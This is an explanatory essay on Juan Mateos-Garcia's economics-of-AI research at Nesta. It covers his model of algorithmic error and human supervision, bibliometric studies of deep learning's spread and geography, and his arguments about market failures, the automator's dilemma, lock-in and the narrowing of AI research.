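# Juan Mateos-Garcia's research on the economics of AI at Nesta

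## Algorithmic error and AI as a general purpose technology, 2017 to mid-2018

Juan Mateos-Garcia is an economist who led data research at Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation. He wrote there about how artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through an economy and why markets may steer it badly. His work on AI at Nesta began in 2017 with a small mathematical model of what an algorithm's mistakes cost. A much larger statistical study followed a year later. It examined deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks to learn patterns from large datasets.

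He took an economics degree at the University of Salamanca and a master's in science and technology policy at SPRU, the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex, according to CCCB Lab's *Juan Mateos García*, a profile from his early time in Nesta's creative economics team. Before Nesta he held research posts at SPRU and the University of Brighton. His job title changed several times, and most of the profiles that give it are undated. In May 2017 he was Head of Innovation Mapping. He later became Director of Innovation Mapping, the title given in The Conversation's *Juan Mateos-Garcia*. Nesta's page for former staff, *Juan Mateos-Garcia*, lists him as Director of Data Analytics.

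Innovation mapping means working out who is developing what, and where, often from data collected for other purposes. Mateos-Garcia used records from Meetup, GitHub, Kickstarter and Twitter, and led the development of Arloesiadur, a data platform for innovation policy in Wales, as he explains in Robohub's *Juan Mateos-Garcia*. The case for mapping was that governments were launching large innovation programmes with poor information. In his slides *Mapping Ecosystems*, Mateos-Garcia (2018) called the available maps "simplified, aggregated, obsolete" and the territory complex, diverse and dynamic. Such maps tend to miss technologies that are only a few years old.

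### What a wrong decision costs

Mateos-Garcia first set out the error model in a Nesta blog post, which Robohub, a robotics site, reprinted in full as *To err is algorithm* (2017). Brands had just found their YouTube adverts running alongside hate videos, and politicians were pressing Facebook about fake news. Mateos-Garcia argued that an algorithm making routine predictions will get some of them wrong even when its data are unbiased, so an organisation that automates more decisions will make more good decisions and more errors. This was a more basic problem than biased data, the subject of much of the discussion of algorithmic harm at the time.

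The model draws on a 1985 paper by the economists Raj Sah and Joe Stiglitz on how organisations cope with human error. They concluded that hierarchies, where superiors check their juniors' choices, tend to reject more good projects, while flat organisations tend to accept more bad ones. Which design is better depends on the setting. Mateos-Garcia put a fallible algorithm at the bottom of the hierarchy and a human checker above it.

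Take an online video company that matches adverts to millions of videos. Its algorithm makes the right match with probability $a$, its accuracy. A right match earns a reward $r$ and a wrong one costs a penalty $p$. The expected value of one decision is

$$E = ar - (1-a)p$$

which is positive when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} > \frac{p}{r}.$$

An algorithm is worth using only if its odds of being right exceed the ratio of the penalty for a wrong decision to the reward for a right one. That ratio is enormous for a nuclear power station but tiny for television recommendations, where people just ignore a bad suggestion and a mediocre algorithm will do.

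Suppose the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time, a correct decision gains 1 and an error loses 20. The odds of a correct decision are 9 to 1, below the loss-to-gain ratio of 20, so the algorithm fails the test. On average, each decision is worth $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$. Accuracy would have to exceed 20/21, or about 95.2 per cent, before the company should let the algorithm run on its own.

Now the company hires people to check a share $k$ of the decisions and correct any errors they find. Before the cost of checking, a decision is worth

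$$E_s = ar + (1-a)kr - (1-a)(1-k)p.$$

The last term covers errors in decisions that nobody checks. Equation 4 of the blog post misprints it as $(1-a)kp$, which would penalise the company for the errors its staff caught, but equation 6 has the right term. Subtracting the unsupervised value leaves the gain from supervision, $(r+p)(1-a)k$. Each error caught is worth $r+p$ because the company avoids the penalty and collects the reward. With 80 per cent of decisions checked, the gain in the example is $21 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 1.68$, and the value of a decision rises from $-1.1$ to $0.58$.

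Mateos-Garcia's rule is that supervision makes sense when this gain exceeds its cost. The rule compares supervised and unsupervised algorithms, but the company can also decline to make the decision at all. In the example, checking that costs 1 per decision meets the rule because 1 is less than 1.68, but it still loses money because 1 is more than 0.58. The post gives examples of companies avoiding decisions and supervising them. YouTube had started blocking adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views, where a good match earned little and a bad one could be expensive. Facebook had announced that it would hire 3,000 people to moderate content, almost a fifth of its workforce at the time.

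The arithmetic assumes that the checkers never err, which Mateos-Garcia himself called a very strong assumption. If the staff look at 80 per cent of decisions but spot only half of the errors among them, the value in the example falls back to $-0.26$. If they spot fewer than about 52 per cent of errors, the company makes a loss even when they check every decision. In the post, he treats human fallibility as a drop in the checkers' productivity and suggests extra layers of human and algorithmic supervision as a remedy. That is reasonable where errors are visible on a second look, but less so where the checker has the same blind spots as the machine.

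### Limits to scale

So far the model covers one decision. Mateos-Garcia also asked whether anything stops a company from automating more decisions, and expected accuracy to fall as their number $n$ grows. Algorithms learn from experience, but more decisions bring more unusual cases, and circumstances change. Google's system for predicting flu outbreaks from searches, for example, broke down when people changed how they searched. People also have more to gain from gaming a popular algorithm. Mateos-Garcia described the idea that these "entropic forces" outweigh learning as a prior, and the post includes no data to support it.

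If the company holds $k$ constant, the benefit of one more decision works out as

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial n} = kr + \left(a + n\frac{\partial a}{\partial n}\right)(1-k)(r+p) - (1-k)p.$$

(The blog post mistakenly has $r$ instead of $kr$ as the first term, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The expression in large brackets is the accuracy of the extra decision minus the loss of accuracy that expansion causes across all the others. In the worked example, with 80 per cent of decisions checked, the benefit of expanding reaches zero when this expression falls to about 0.76, even if checking is free.

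Mateos-Garcia argued that as an organisation grows, most of its wage bill goes on supervising algorithms, because a data scientist who improves an algorithm improves millions of decisions at once, while a supervisor has to check decisions one by one. *To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017), which sets out the formal version of the model, lists "cost inflation in human supervision" among the things that might cap automated decision-making, along with diminishing accuracy and gaming.

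The cost half of this argument needs an assumption that is not in the model. If wages and the supervisors' productivity stay the same, checking the millionth decision costs as much as checking the first. The total cost grows, but so do the rewards. Supervision costs set a separate limit only if the cost per decision rises. The post's only support for this is a remark that costs may spiral as the process becomes bigger and more complicated, so the argument rests mostly on falling accuracy.

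Mateos-Garcia concluded from the model that companies can try out inaccurate algorithms where little is at stake and move them to riskier settings once they improve. Releasing the code as open source software makes this easier. He argued that governments that want more automation in health or criminal justice should pay for research into accuracy and for experiments in how people and algorithms work together. He also advised keeping some human checkers even where errors do little harm, because they notice when performance suddenly drops. Asking users to report errors is cheaper, but some users then have to see harmful content, such as violent videos, before it is flagged.

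Fake news was the hardest of the examples, since the people it harms are mostly outside the company. This is a market failure, in which people and firms pursuing their own interests produce a worse result for society than was available. Suppose the company bears only 5 of the penalty of 20 and the public bears the rest. An unsupervised decision is now worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ to the company, so it goes ahead, even though society still loses 1.1 on average. Mateos-Garcia thought that harms of this kind could justify stronger regulation and more human supervision.

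### Three tests for deep learning

The effect of any of this on a whole economy depends on how far the technology spreads. By then, economists were describing AI as a general purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving, is used in many sectors and prompts further inventions in them. Such technologies can take a long time to bring benefits. American factories gained little from electric power until they rearranged their floors around small electric motors, decades after electricity arrived. General purpose technologies are also prone to coordination failure, a market failure in which potential adopters wait for the technology to settle while the suppliers of skills and infrastructure wait for the adopters.

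The innovation mapping team could use data to check whether deep learning fitted the description. Nesta's blog post *AI eating software* presented emerging findings, and in August 2018 Mateos-Garcia and two Nesta colleagues published the full paper, *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018). They started from the 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work, often before a journal has accepted it, and kept about 134,000 in computer science and statistical machine learning. To screen out junk, they looked up each title in Microsoft's database of academic publications, which had 90 per cent of them. They also took citation counts and authors' institutions from the database, and used a register of research institutions to find the locations.

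The team identified deep learning papers with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that occur together and describes each document as a mix of those groups. Two of the model's 28 topics contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning", and a paper counted as deep learning if it scored at least half of the maximum weight on either. That gave 15,062 papers, or 11 per cent of the total. (A table in the same paper has 15,602, probably because two digits were swapped.) A stricter definition gave 1,604. The team read random samples from both sets, found them about equally relevant and kept the larger set. This choice is defensible, but the number of deep learning papers depends heavily on the definition used.

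The tests follow the definition of a general purpose technology fairly closely.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Deep learning's share of all papers in the dataset | 3% before 2012, 15% afterwards |
| Spread to new fields | Its share within each computer science subject | Up in virtually all subjects after 2012 |
| Impact in those fields | Its share of each subject's most cited quarter of papers | Higher than its share of all papers in most subjects, and more clearly so in recent years |

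The growth result is hard to dispute. The year 2012 is a natural dividing line because a landmark paper on image recognition came out then. Klinger and colleagues also got similar results when they used only the most highly cited papers.

Deep learning spread across subjects, but unevenly. Its papers were concentrated in computer vision, neural networks, artificial intelligence and two overlapping machine learning categories. These fields build the methods or work with images and other unstructured data. All the subjects studied also belong to computer science or the statistics of machine learning. A general purpose technology is supposed to reach industries such as mining and textiles, or their modern counterparts, and a rising share of deep learning papers in databases or robotics falls short of that. An earlier study by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern had looked at publications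 outside computer science, though it relied on keyword searches and did not count computer vision as deep learning.

Deep learning papers averaged 25.6 citations, compared with 18.0 for the others, and 6.2 citations a year, compared with 2.5. But these counts are a limited measure of impact because they don't show who cited the papers. A deep learning paper labelled as robotics counts as a robotics paper, but its citations may come largely from other deep learning researchers, whose numbers were growing fast. Mateos-Garcia and his co-authors partly acknowledge this by writing that the technology has an impact "or at least" attracts attention. They also suggest that computer scientists are less likely than policymakers or entrepreneurs to fall for hype, though they may overestimate the difference.

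Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) questioned whether AI should be called a general purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, they remarked on how quickly the label had stuck, and in their subtitle they proposed "large technical system" instead.

### Where the research clustered

Most of the 2018 paper is about geography. Its measure of specialisation is deep learning's share of a place's papers divided by deep learning's share of papers worldwide. If 15 per cent of a region's papers are on deep learning, compared with 10 per cent worldwide, the region scores 1.5.

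China scored highest of the large countries on the specialisation index. Its share of the world's deep learning papers was more than double its share of the other papers in the dataset, while the United States had about a third of both. China already led before 2012 and its score had barely changed since, although the abstract refers to "China's rise". Singapore and South Korea climbed quickly, and Canada and the United States also gained. Most of the large European countries slipped, but Britain and France did not, and France started low. Bavaria was the only European Union region among the ten most active in the world. Oxfordshire's specialisation increased more than sevenfold, from a smaller base.

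Klinger and colleagues expected this kind of reshuffling to happen early and then stop. Newcomers have a chance while a technology is new and nobody knows which skills will matter, but once a standard design emerges, scale matters more and activity concentrates in fewer places. The data partly fit this pattern. The top ten countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers dropped suddenly around 2012 and then recovered, staying between roughly 50 and 70 per cent from 2009 to 2017. The top thirty regions followed the same course. Klinger and colleagues concluded that the window for new entrants might be closing. But the rest of computer science shows a similar dip, and they acknowledged that arXiv's growing popularity could explain it. A firmer finding is that deep learning was more concentrated than computer science as a whole in every year they studied.

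To explain why some regions do better than others, the team hypothesised that researchers benefit from having potential users of their work nearby, which would ease the coordination failure. They took company data from Crunchbase, a business directory with 257,000 organisations, and trained a classifier to predict a company's sector from its description. They then ran the classifier on the abstracts of research papers to see which industries each subject resembled. Some of the matches reflect only shared words, such as game theory with gaming. The results let them estimate, for 451 regions, how specialisation in deep learning after 2012 related to each region's earlier research and industry.

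Related research on its own predicted later specialisation, with a coefficient of 0.155 on standardised variables. When the combination of related research and related industry was added to the model, its coefficient was 0.229 and the coefficient for related research alone fell to about zero. The combination of related research and a large technology sector of any kind had a coefficient of 0.207. Both combinations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The same pattern appeared in computer vision and machine learning, but mostly not in older subjects such as logic or network architecture.

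This supports the hypothesis, though not strongly. Adding the two combinations raised the share of variation that the model explains from 14.6 to 16.5 per cent, so they account for little of the difference between regions. The effect of the research-industry combination is also hard to separate from the effects of its two components, because the variables are correlated. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) report correlations of 0.64 and 0.63 between the combination and its components in *Deep learning, deep change?*, the version they presented at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research a year later. Money, skilled people or a helpful government could also explain why a place has both good universities and good companies.

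Being in China mattered far more. Other things equal, a Chinese region scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher. The authors point to access to data and supportive policy as possible reasons. Crunchbase's coverage may be another, because Chinese provinces feature much less in it than in the research data. If Crunchbase misses Chinese companies, their influence will appear in the model as an effect of being in China.

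In a footnote to the 2019 version, the team also explains that it left out papers by researchers at multinational corporations because it could not tie such companies to a single place. Yet it defends arXiv as a source on industrial research by pointing out that Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei are among the most active deep learning institutions in it. The maps therefore omit some of the largest producers of deep learning research. The coefficients changed slightly between versions, but the conclusions stayed the same, including when the journal *Scientometrics* published the paper in 2021.

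Publication data cannot show whether any of this made an economy richer. The dataset does not include prices, wages, sales or output, or record which businesses used deep learning. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume research clusters are a proxy for industrial development, and that countries and industries may differ in how readily they post papers. They wanted to add data on patents and companies' financial results. Even those data would have come too early to settle the question, because in 2018 one would expect a lot of research and stagnant productivity whether deep learning was a technology like electricity or an academic fashion.

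The paper's closing pages raise one more question that counting papers could not settle. Critics complained that deep learning needed huge datasets, was brittle and could not be interpreted. The authors wondered which rival approaches researchers had set aside, and whether keeping some of them going would be wise, so that the economy did not commit too early to an inferior design.

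## The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence, late 2018

At the end of 2018, Mateos-Garcia made the worry about committing too early to an inferior design part of a wider argument. In the abstract of his essay *The complex economics of artificial intelligence*, he wrote that AI helps organisations make decisions but also makes the economy around them more complex, which raises the risk of bad outcomes. He explained the mechanisms and remedies in a summary with the same title on Nesta's website.

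The title echoes the subtitle of *Prediction Machines: The Simple Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb published that year. They treated AI as a fall in the price of prediction, by which they meant filling in missing information. When prediction gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the things that complement it, such as human judgement, become more valuable. Amazon, for example, can predict what each visitor might buy and tailor its shop to them. On this view, the main questions are how fast AI spreads and whom it displaces. Their 2018 policy paper, *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses privacy, trade and liability rules as influences on the spread of AI, and labour and competition policy as ways of handling the consequences.

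Mateos-Garcia accepted that AI makes prediction cheaper, but objected that economists on all sides of the debate about jobs seemed to assume that AI systems would "succeed" once organisations adopted them. In the summary he pointed to a year of failures in social media, criminal justice and self-driving cars, with no sign of mass unemployment. This is a little unfair to Agrawal and his co-authors, since liability rules only matter if products sometimes do harm. They disagreed more about the technology itself. Agrawal and his co-authors mostly asked what follows from cheaper prediction, whereas Mateos-Garcia thought AI could develop along several paths, some better for society than others, and that research policy should aim for better AI as well as more of it.

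A list of controversies doesn't show how often AI fails, or how the costs of failure compare with the benefits. In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave another explanation for the lack of upheaval, arguing that firms first have to spend years building up data, skills and new ways of working. Mateos-Garcia discussed their paper in *The Economics of AI Today* (The Gradient, 2020), where he complained that economists included error and supervision in these investments instead of modelling them separately.

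Mateos-Garcia defined AI systems in the summary as "socio-technical systems whose function is to inform or automate behaviours in dynamic ...". This definition includes systems that do not use deep learning. AI systems have sensors that collect information, analysers that turn it into decisions, and effectors that carry out the decisions. In a ride-hailing service, these might be the phones that report people's locations, the software that matches passengers with drivers, and the message that sends a driver to a pickup. The analyser can include people who set goals and check results, and the whole system operates within an organisation and a market.

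### Experiments that others can copy

An organisation can't know in advance what AI will do for it. It has to hire people, change its processes and set up the kind of supervision described in the 2017 error model, and all this may fail. Mateos-Garcia expected optimistic industries such as advertising to adopt AI quickly, perhaps too quickly, while health and government held back because their mistakes are more serious. Ready-made products from other industries might also not suit health and government.

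Part of the problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Suppose a hospital could spend £100,000 on a trial of an AI system and learn something worth £60,000 to it, and ten other hospitals could use what it learned and gain £20,000 each. The trial would be worth £260,000 to the eleven hospitals together, but the first hospital would lose £40,000 by running it, which is a market failure in the strict sense.

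Uneven adoption is not necessarily a market failure. Under the error model, a hospital should wait for a more accurate algorithm than an advertiser needs, so some of the gap in adoption between them is prudent. The summary has no data to distinguish prudent delay from delay caused by a lack of trials. Excessive optimism is not in itself a market failure either, though it can waste a lot of money.

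Mateos-Garcia proposed experimenting and sharing the evidence, including through randomised trials and perhaps an independent "Artificial Intelligence Growth Lab", to find out which uses of algorithms work. Sharing results makes them more useful but also easier to copy, so sharing alone would give the hospital even less reason to go first. Somebody else would therefore have to pay for the trial. One of his models was Nesta's Digital R&D funds, a funding scheme that evaluated experiments thoroughly so that others could learn from them.

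### Products that buyers cannot judge

Mateos-Garcia also argued that AI markets are full of information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows more than the other and can exploit this. Scientists can exaggerate their results to funders, who have cut off AI research before when it didn't deliver what was promised. Companies can misuse personal data, deploy brittle systems in unsuitable settings, or pass off human work as an algorithm's.

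In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half of the diagnostic tools on sale are worth £100 to a clinic and half are worth £20, and the clinic can't tell them apart. It will pay at most £60, the average value. If a good tool costs £80 to make, its developer will stop selling it and only the bad ones will remain. Mateos-Garcia predicted similar results for AI, including races to the bottom in safety. He thought buyers in some markets might abandon AI altogether after a catastrophe.

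This too is a market failure in the strict sense, but not all of his examples fit. He included algorithms that mistake noise for signal, pursue the wrong goal or behave in unexpected ways. Developers often understand these faults no better than their customers do. In those cases a duty to disclose does little, because nobody has the information to disclose.

He expected both the copying problem and the trust problem to concentrate markets further. A firm that fears imitation may keep its experiments secret and seek control of datasets, computing infrastructure or skills that rivals can't easily match. A firm that doesn't trust its suppliers may do more of its AI research and development in-house. Both are easier for large companies, while smaller ones must either buy products they can't judge or go without them. The reasoning is plausible, but Nesta's summary doesn't estimate how much concentration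 either response would cause. Building in-house may also be the cheapest way to get a system that works.

Mateos-Garcia proposed transparency and compliance to address the trust problem. Companies and governments were publishing many ethical codes, but he doubted that these would prevent misbehaviour without legal requirements on which systems organisations may deploy and with what safeguards. To avoid stifling new ideas, he wanted regulators to look for suitable rules while a market was still forming, and to use experiments to learn where AI needed tighter control.

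### The automator's dilemma

People also make choices about AI as consumers and voters. Someone who picks the cheapest car-hailing app doesn't see how closely the company monitors its drivers. A voter who wants cheaper public services may not think of the people who depend on them and could be harmed by biased decisions. Mateos-Garcia argued that if everybody behaves this way, they may all end up with more automation than they want, a problem he called the automator's dilemma.

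He gave no figures, but an invented example shows how it could work. Each of 100 people can save £10 by choosing an automated service. Each choice costs all 100 people, including the chooser, £0.20 each in lost safety or privacy. The chooser is £9.80 better off, but the group bears a cost of £20. If everyone chooses the service, each person saves £10 and loses £20, ending up £10 worse off than if nobody had. A person who refuses when the other 99 accept does even worse, losing £19.80 instead of £10.

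The result depends on how large the £0.20 is and what it consists of. If it were less than £0.10, everyone would be better off. Many of the harms Mateos-Garcia had in mind were worse jobs rather than losses of safety or privacy. Suppose the service saves 100 passengers £10 each and costs ten drivers £80 each in earnings. The passengers gain £1,000 and the drivers lose £800, so the passengers could compensate the drivers and still be better off, but nothing obliges them to. That may well be unjust, but it's a dispute about fairness rather than a market failure in the strict sense. The same applies to his warning that powerful groups might steer automation towards other people's jobs and away from their own, unless their lobbying also makes the economy less productive.

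Lost jobs can also cause inefficiency. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, who found that automation is inefficient when displaced workers can't borrow while they move to new work. In "The Wrong Kind of AI?", Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo trace the problem to the kind of AI being developed. They worried that the industry ignores the indirect effects of what it builds, such as disruption in the labour market, and that some of its leaders favour mass automation regardless. The result may be AI that is good enough to replace workers but not productive enough to create much demand for labour elsewhere. The customers in Mateos-Garcia's analysis would then be choosing among products already skewed towards automation.

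Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have since built a formal model of a similar trap among competing firms. In the model, laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. For example, a worker might cost £100 and the AI replacement £30. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining £70 in the sector, so each layoff removes £35 of demand. With ten equal firms, the one that automates saves £70 and loses only £3.50 in sales. Tasks get harder to automate, and each firm keeps automating until fitting AI to the next task costs £66.50. If the firms decided together, they would stop when that cost reached £35. In this example, they automate 1.9 times as much as they would together, and the ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows.

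Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the loss harms both workers and owners, which would make it a true market failure. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because they count profits and wages but not what buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic version of their model, output stays the same when demand falls and only the price drops, so part of what firms lose goes to buyers. The model also implies that market concentration would reduce excessive automation, because a monopolist would bear all of the lost demand and so would not automate too much. This is awkward for Mateos-Garcia, who feared both concentration and excessive automation.

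His answer to the dilemma was solidarity, which covered two different policies. The first was for social groups to negotiate what AI should be for, with the results written into research programmes and regulation. He admired the public process behind the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. The second was to help people who lose out, through measures such as training, a share in the ownership of AI or a basic income.

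Help of this kind suits the drivers' case, where the gains are large enough to share. It doesn't get the 100 people out of their trap, because a person with a basic income still gains £9.80 by choosing the automated service. Promises not to choose it don't work either, since everyone gains £9.80 by breaking them. A charge of more than £9.80 each time someone chooses the service would work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar result for firms. Training and worker shareholding reduce the excess automation without ending it, a basic income leaves it unchanged, and voluntary agreements collapse. Only a tax on automation, £31.50 per task in the example, restores the joint optimum. So solidarity would have to lead to binding rules, which Mateos-Garcia allowed for when he included regulation.

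### Lock-in

The fourth kind of complexity concerns time. Mateos-Garcia asked what the engineers and planners of the early combustion engine would have done if they had known about congestion and climate change. He feared that AI was becoming path dependent, meaning that early choices shape later ones, and that this could lead to lock-in, where an inferior technology becomes too costly to leave. Puffert gives the example of railway tracks in *Path Dependence*. The engineer George Stephenson copied the width of old coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have preferred a broader track.

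The standard explanation comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one of his examples, technology A is better at first but B has more potential:

| Payoff to the next adopter | No earlier adopters | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
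| Technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. This makes A slightly better for the next person and leaves B unchanged, so everyone else chooses A too. If payoffs rise in steps after every ten adoptions, 100 people get a total of 1,450 from A when they could have had 1,750 from B.

Mateos-Garcia suggested that deep learning might become entrenched despite its weaknesses. Its critics feared that researchers would keep patching those weaknesses with more data and computing power, and that society would adapt to them instead of looking for something better. As an example of such adaptation, he mentioned plans to redesign cities around unreliable self-driving cars. He saw a similar risk in platforms that offer free services in exchange for personal data, because they are hard to displace once users are accustomed to them. He recommended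 that governments watch for technological monocultures and support alternatives, as the European Commission was doing with DECODE, a project to give people control over their own data.

Arthur's table assumes that B will turn out better, but in 2018 nobody knew whether any rival to deep learning would. Liebowitz and Margolis made this the central objection to lock-in arguments in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that history matters, but call the result a market failure only if somebody could have recognised a better path and there was a feasible way to take it. In their example of the VHS and Beta video formats, the market failed if most buyers preferred Beta and chose VHS only because they didn't know that others agreed with them. If nobody could have known about Beta's later advantages when people bought VHS, the choice was at worst regrettable.

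They also doubt that avoidable mistakes last long, because somebody can usually profit by correcting them. For example, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. This argument is less reassuring for AI methods than for video recorders, because researchers often publish their methods openly, leaving no owner to recover the early losses. Puffert adds that lock-in often happens because people can't foresee how new technologies will develop. That is a good defence of path dependence as an account of history, but it gives a government no obvious way to do better.

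### Whether a government could find a better path

Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, describes a market failure that arises even when everyone agrees on each technology's chances, so a government may not need to know which technology will win to address it. A scientist divides their time between a technology in use today and an alternative that people may need later. Work on the current technology pays immediately, while work on the alternative pays only if demand shifts. By then, someone else may have improved on the alternative and taken the reward, in which case society benefits from the improvement but the original scientist gets nothing for it.

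Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the alternative replaces today's technology and a 50 per cent chance that someone improves on the scientist's work first. Suppose also that each improvement raises quality by 20 per cent and that the probability of success is the square root of the share of time spent. In Acemoglu's simplest model, the scientist then spends about 4 per cent of their time on the alternative, while a planner maximising the value of output would choose about 11 per cent. The market therefore provides too little diversity, although the planner would still put most of the effort into today's technology.

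This gives Mateos-Garcia's case for diversity a much firmer basis than the combustion engine example does, and he cited the paper in 2020. But how much diversity to fund depends on probabilities that nobody has measured for AI. Acemoglu warns that cases where more variety would have turned out better don't prove that it was the better choice beforehand. Robin Cowan's 1991 model, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, supports a similar conclusion. Each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is. Private users ignore the value of that information to others, so a planner can do better by paying for more trials. In both models, the public body only needs to keep several options open for a while. Timing matters because Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift an economy that is already locked in.

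Steering AI towards particular social results is harder. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, question the idea that researchers should aim to assist workers rather than automate their tasks, because "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the same maps, with ride-hailing apps, let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

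In Agrawal and colleagues' model, AI takes over the one task in a job that needs a rare skill. Total wages in the sector can rise and inequality can fall if many workers lack the skill, but the same AI can push wages down if every worker already has it. Policymakers can't tell from the technology alone which will happen, so Agrawal and colleagues want them to judge outcomes. This is sound advice where policy is easy to reverse, but where lock-in is a danger, the outcomes may become clear only when it is hard to change course.

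Ride-hailing was also one of Mateos-Garcia's examples of the automator's dilemma. He focused on how precarious and closely monitored the work is, while Agrawal and colleagues focused on the people who could now get it. More data on wages and hours would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because people can still disagree about how to weigh a taxi driver's loss against a newcomer's gain. Mateos-Garcia acknowledged in the summary that societies don't agree on what they want from AI, and hoped that public debate and policy experiments would help them find out. Governments also have some of the weaknesses he described, since scientists can oversell their work to public funders as easily as to private ones, and the vested interests he feared can lobby officials.

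These difficulties are a stronger argument against picking a particular kind of AI than against funding trials or supporting several lines of research. Even the case for more diversity assumed that AI research had too little of it. Mateos-Garcia conceded in The Gradient that "the evidence base is lacking" on this point, and his team at Nesta had already begun to measure that diversity.

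## Private companies and the narrowing of AI research, 2019 to 2022

In *A Semantic Analysis of the Recent Evolution of AI Research*, Nesta's innovation mapping team had already reported that deep learning's share of AI papers on arXiv had risen fourfold since 2012, while the share using statistical methods had halved. But a field can switch methods without becoming narrower, because researchers may apply the new method to a wider range of problems. The team therefore needed to measure thematic diversity, meaning how many topics the research covers, how evenly it covers them, and how different they are from one another.

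In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the diversity of AI research and asked how private companies affected it. They released the first version in September 2020 and a revised one in January 2022.

### Why companies might narrow the field

Their main reason for valuing diversity was resilience. If deep learning runs into limits, or society's needs change, a field that has kept other methods going can turn to them. Deep learning itself relies on backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors. Backpropagation was of little practical use for decades, until computers and datasets were large enough. But this is a single success, and it doesn't show how many neglected methods never become useful.

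Diversity can also make a technology more inclusive, since a method that suits a search engine may not suit a hospital, and people with different political values may want different designs. And it gives inventors more methods to combine. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique.

Large internet companies own huge datasets and computing systems, so they gain the most from methods that need both. Many of their products can tolerate mistakes, so deep learning's brittleness matters less to them than to a hospital. Competition may narrow research further. Klinger and colleagues drew on a 2017 model by Bryan and Lemus in which firms race towards the inventions that pay off soonest and neglect work with larger benefits later. In that model, subsidising all research equally intensifies the race.

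Companies can influence universities too. Academics work with them to get data and computing power, take jobs with them, and use their free software, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. But a booming field also attracts newcomers and new applications, so the team had no firm expectation about the overall trend.

### Measuring diversity

The researchers started with all 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. Finding the AI papers was harder than finding deep learning papers had been in 2018, because they now wanted to include older methods. In the first version, they began with the almost 89,000 papers in four arXiv categories covering artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and machine learning. To find AI papers filed elsewhere, they listed words that were unusually common in each category, added words that appeared in similar contexts,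 and searched for other papers that used them often. This brought the total to roughly 110,000.

The team used their judgement to set the cut-off. When they set it too low, they included economics papers about agents and preferences, which would have made AI research look more diverse than it was. They then used a topic model to identify 750 topics in the abstracts and dropped 193, many of which were collections of stock academic phrases.

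They measured diversity in three ways, each with three different settings. Balance is about how evenly research divides between topics. One version of it uses the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which economists also use to measure market concentration. The economist Martin Weitzman's measure, which he had applied to species of crane, ignores the shares and adds up distances between topics on a kind of family tree. The Rao-Stirling index combines shares and distances:

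$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$. The sum covers ordered pairs, so each pair of topics counts twice. Topics that often occur in the same papers are close together.

An invented field with three topics shows how the measures differ. The last column uses a simple sum of the three distances between topics instead of Weitzman's tree.

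| Shares | Distances | 1 minus Herfindahl | Rao-Stirling | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | All 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3 |
| Equal | One pair 0.2, the others 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 2.2 |

When one topic takes over, balance and Rao-Stirling halve, but Weitzman's distance measure doesn't change. A handful of papers on an unusual topic can keep Weitzman's measure high even if nearly everyone has abandoned that topic. Balance and Rao-Stirling are closely related, and they are identical when all the distances between topics are 1. Their very similar results for AI research are therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

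### Diversity after 2012

The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity in AI research rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from about 2017. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. The most popular topics' share of research fell until about 2017, then stabilised and began to rise.

Klinger and colleagues use "narrowing" for both stagnation and decline, and most of what they found is stagnation. It followed a large rise and lasted less than four years, the last of which was an incomplete year of data. A few more years of data could have shown whether it was a pause or the start of a real decline.

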